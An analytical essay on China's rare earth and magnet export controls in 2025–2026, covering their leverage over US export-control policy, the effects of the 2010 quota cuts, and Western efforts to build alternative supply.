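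Magnet exports did better than exports of the raw materials. Evenett found that in the first six months after the Busan truce, China exported about a quarter more magnets to the world than in the same months of the four previous years, but 9 percent fewer to the United States. The shortfall has since grown. By July 2026 shipments to American buyers were 20 percent below their 2022–24 average (Semafor, *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce*, 2026). In August they fell to 512 tonnes, 13 percent less than a year earlier (MiningMX, *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit*, 2026).

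Evenett also found that China's dysprosium exports had risen almost fivefold, while analysts quoted in The Northern Miner's *China's rare earths lead seen lasting post-summit* put them far below normal. Evenett counted only pure metals, and China exported less than 12 tonnes of dysprosium metal in six months. It exports much more dysprosium as oxides and other compounds. Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials fell by 82 percent in the first half of 2026, to 13 tons (Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026)), which implies about 72 tons before the decline. The metal exports are therefore too small to show that supplies have returned to normal.

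The same distinction matters in judging whether Beijing has punished Japan, whose prime minister had angered it with remarks about Taiwan. Evenett found no sign of punishment because Japan received 50 percent more magnets than usual. But China tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan in January 2026, and Japan received no Chinese dysprosium in four of the next six months. Selling magnets while withholding the material for making them would hurt Japan's magnet makers but leave its carmakers supplied, though the figures cannot show whether Beijing intended this.

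### Whether minerals made Washington ease its controls

The best evidence that China's mineral controls influenced American policy is the postponement of the US rule on subsidiaries. In September 2025 Washington extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have restricted thousands more Chinese businesses. At Busan it postponed the rule for a year, and China suspended its October controls for the same period. The Wire China (2025) concluded that the rare earth restrictions had forced the delay. The truce also covered soybeans, port fees, tariffs linked to fentanyl and the ownership of TikTok, so minerals were not China's only leverage. But Washington is unlikely to have postponed such a large measure within weeks for soybeans alone.

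Chip-design software is nearly as clear a case, because Washington lifted its restrictions in July 2025 after China agreed to resume licensing magnets. The link between magnets and sales of Nvidia's H20 chip is weaker. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that summer that the decision to allow H20 sales was part of the magnet deal. But Nvidia had lobbied hard for those sales, and an official under attack for approving them had reason to say they were allowed in return for something valuable. Washington approved the more powerful H200 after the truce, and the Busan terms did not require it.

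Washington tightened its controls again despite Beijing's vow to retaliate against such restrictions. The rule on chips in foreign data centers took effect on November 19, 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Five days later, Beijing extended the gallium suspension instead of retaliating. Chinese officials may be saving their response for January, when both suspensions run out, or for the stricter bills before Congress. They may also doubt that another cutoff would help China more than it hurt it. In either case, China's mineral controls have won it delays and exemptions but have not prevented new US controls.

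CSIS argues that China's hold over rare earths has repeatedly restrained American use of tariffs, sanctions and export controls. It has good evidence that this happened in the two deals of 2025. Measures that Washington considered and never announced would also support the argument, but outsiders can't count them.

### Coercion, deterrence or balancing

The mineral controls hardly count as internal balancing, because they exploit dominance China already had. Refusing to sell dysprosium does not help SMIC make a better chip, but it penalizes the United States for its policies. This is coercion when Beijing wants Washington to withdraw a measure, and deterrence when Beijing wants to prevent the next one. Xi had already claimed such a deterrent in 2020.

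China's mineral leverage tends to weaken with use, because each cutoff gives customers another reason to find a different supplier. This is another way it differs from a chip plant, where engineers get better with practice.

China used rare earths as leverage before the United States restricted any chips. In 2010 it halted rare earth shipments to Japan during a dispute over islands that both countries claim. Its counter-controls are therefore partly a continuation of an older practice, though American pressure gave China new occasions to use it and led it to write much more elaborate rules. China officially presents the controls as ordinary management of strategic resources, as in China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026). The dates in the table make this unlikely to be the whole explanation.

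It is still reasonable to call the controls balancing. Papageorgiou and colleagues count Western export controls as balancing against China, and anyone who agrees must count China's controls as balancing too. Power is also relative, so if American factories make fewer missiles and jet engines for lack of magnets and yttrium, the military gap narrows even without a Chinese buildup. The political scientist Robert Pape uses "soft balancing" for efforts to frustrate a stronger state by economic and diplomatic means, and the mineral controls fit that description well.

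The October 2025 package comes closest to balancing in the narrow sense. According to CSIS, it restricted exports of refining equipment and know-how and limited the work of Chinese specialists on foreign projects. These measures protect an industrial lead as well as putting pressure on a rival, but protecting an existing lead is different from building a new one. Beijing also agreed to suspend the whole package three weeks after announcing it.

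The controls may help internal balancing most by giving China time. Washington postponed its rule on subsidiaries for a year, which let thousands of Chinese companies keep buying American tools and parts. If chipmakers used that year to stock up or to test Chinese replacements, then China's coercive threat to restrict magnet exports helped it build chip capacity, and so supported internal balancing without being a form of it.

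### What the 2010 cuts did to China's customers

In July 2010 China cut its rare earth export quota for the rest of the year by 72 percent. The cut and the halt in shipments to Japan that September together drove prices up by a factor of 10 to 45, depending on the metal. The United States, Japan and the European Union challenged the restrictions at the World Trade Organization and won in 2014. China lifted the quotas in 2015.

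Alfaro and colleagues used the episode to study what happens to industries that lose a material they can't easily replace. They estimated how much of each rare earth every manufacturing industry needed and how hard that rare earth was to replace, then compared more and less exposed industries from 2002 to 2018. They also used a language model to search about 30,000 rare earth patents for those that helped manufacturers use less of the metals or none.

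Outside China, an industry whose exposure was one standard deviation above average had 7.4 percent more such patents after the cuts. Its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster than those of an industry with average exposure. Japan and Europe gained most, while the effect on American exports was too small to distinguish from chance. In China, where rare earths stayed plentiful, exposed industries showed no comparable gain.

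A shortage of rare earths can lead manufacturers to redesign products to use less of them, because they can't simply use more of something else. Suppose rare earths make up $5 of the cost of a $100 motor. A redesign that halves the amount saves $2.50, or 2.5 percent, which may not justify the work. If rare earth prices rise tenfold, the motor costs $145, and the same redesign saves $25, or 17 percent. Once the company has the new design, it keeps it even if prices fall again.

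Electric cars and wind power both use many magnets, so their growth might explain some of the patents, although Alfaro and colleagues accounted for each industry's overall patenting and for subsidies. The surge also faded after 2015, when China lifted its quotas but demand for electric cars kept rising, which suggests that the shortage caused much of the surge. Their comparison shows only that exposed industries did better than other industries, not that the restrictions made any country richer. In their model, innovation roughly cancels the losses of China's customers in the long run. If technology stays fixed, as it largely does in the first years, China gains a great deal and its customers lose.

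*Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries* (2025) is less encouraging for importers. It links insecure supply to weaker export performance in industries that use rare earths. The two findings can both be true if a sudden shock leads existing manufacturers to use less rare earth material, while a lasting risk discourages new ones from starting.

The 2010 cuts backfired mainly because foreign manufacturers learned to use less of the Chinese product. Foreign mines and refineries hardly replaced it. Molycorp, the American company that owned Mountain Pass, went bankrupt in 2015 after prices fell. The Australian company Lynas began refining in Malaysia in 2013 and survived with the help of Japanese public money. The closest Chinese parallel is DeepSeek's success in getting more out of each chip, rather than the growth of Chinese toolmakers that critics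 of the chip controls expect.

### Replacing Chinese minerals since 2025

The US government has tried to avoid a repeat of Molycorp's failure. In July 2025, three months after China imposed licensing on heavy rare earths, the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass. The Pentagon also guaranteed the company $110 per kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, the main magnet material, for ten years. If the market price drops to $60, the government covers the $50 difference, so large amounts of cheap Chinese material can't easily drive the company out of business. The Pentagon also promised to buy everything that MP Materials' planned second magnet plant makes.

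CSIS counts more than $7.3 billion in American public money committed to rare earths in about a year. Washington has put $2 billion more into its defense stockpile, started a separate reserve for industry called Project Vault, and signed more than 40 mineral agreements with other governments, most of them not legally binding. In balance-of-power theory, the investments at home are internal balancing and the agreements are external balancing. The United States responded quickly, as China did after the ZTE ban. In both countries, officials had known about the dependence for years, and a sudden cutoff led them to act.

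CSIS says that China's controls have "backfired" because they led to so much international coordination. This treats a rival's effort as if it were new capacity, a mistake that critics of the American chip controls also often make. Tons produced, which CSIS itself proposes, is a better measure. In 2025 the United States produced 8,900 tons of rare earth compounds and metals, its most in decades but only a third of what it consumed. It imported another 18,100 tons, 71 percent of it from China.

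Refining has become somewhat less concentrated. The top supplier's share fell from more than 90 percent in 2023 to 85 percent in 2025, and could fall to 70 percent by 2035 if planned projects open on time, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security* (2026). Much of the decline so far must come from projects that began before April 2025, because a refinery takes years to build. Even this small change should reduce Chinese leverage. Under the formula used earlier for American technology, with the same assumption about buyers' flexibility, a complete cutoff multiplies costs by about 3.3 when China's share is 91 percent, 2.6 at 85 percent and 1.8 at 70 percent. The real damage would be worse at first, because the formula assumes that other suppliers can expand without raising their prices.

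Magnet production outside China is further behind. By 2035, planned production would use only about a third of the rare earths expected from mines outside China. One supplier outside China sells the equipment for an important step in making high-performance magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. New refineries outside the dominant producing country also cost about 50 percent more to run. Without public support, many of these projects would lose money whenever China chose to sell freely.

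The total cost is modest, however. The IEA estimates that supplying the rest of the world with magnet rare earths would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, less than half of what CSIS thinks China has spent on chips since 2014. Buyers could also afford the higher prices, since tripling the cost of rare earths would add about 0.1 percent to the price of a car. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, argues that China's leverage has peaked and is already declining. It is probably right that the leverage is declining, but the decline could take a decade or more.

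Japan's experience suggests that reducing dependence on Chinese rare earths is slow. After China cut supplies in 2010, Japan invested $250 million in Lynas, helped its manufacturers reduce their use of rare earths by 30 percent, and funded projects from Namibia to France. Lynas produced its first commercial dysprosium in May 2025, about 14 years after Japan began this effort. When Chinese supplies shrank in 2026, Japan still could not find enough elsewhere.

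From January 1, 2027, nine days before China's suspension of its broadest controls ends, the United States bars its defense manufacturers from using Chinese rare earths or magnets. CSIS doubted in 2026 that the manufacturers could comply unless much more capacity opened first.
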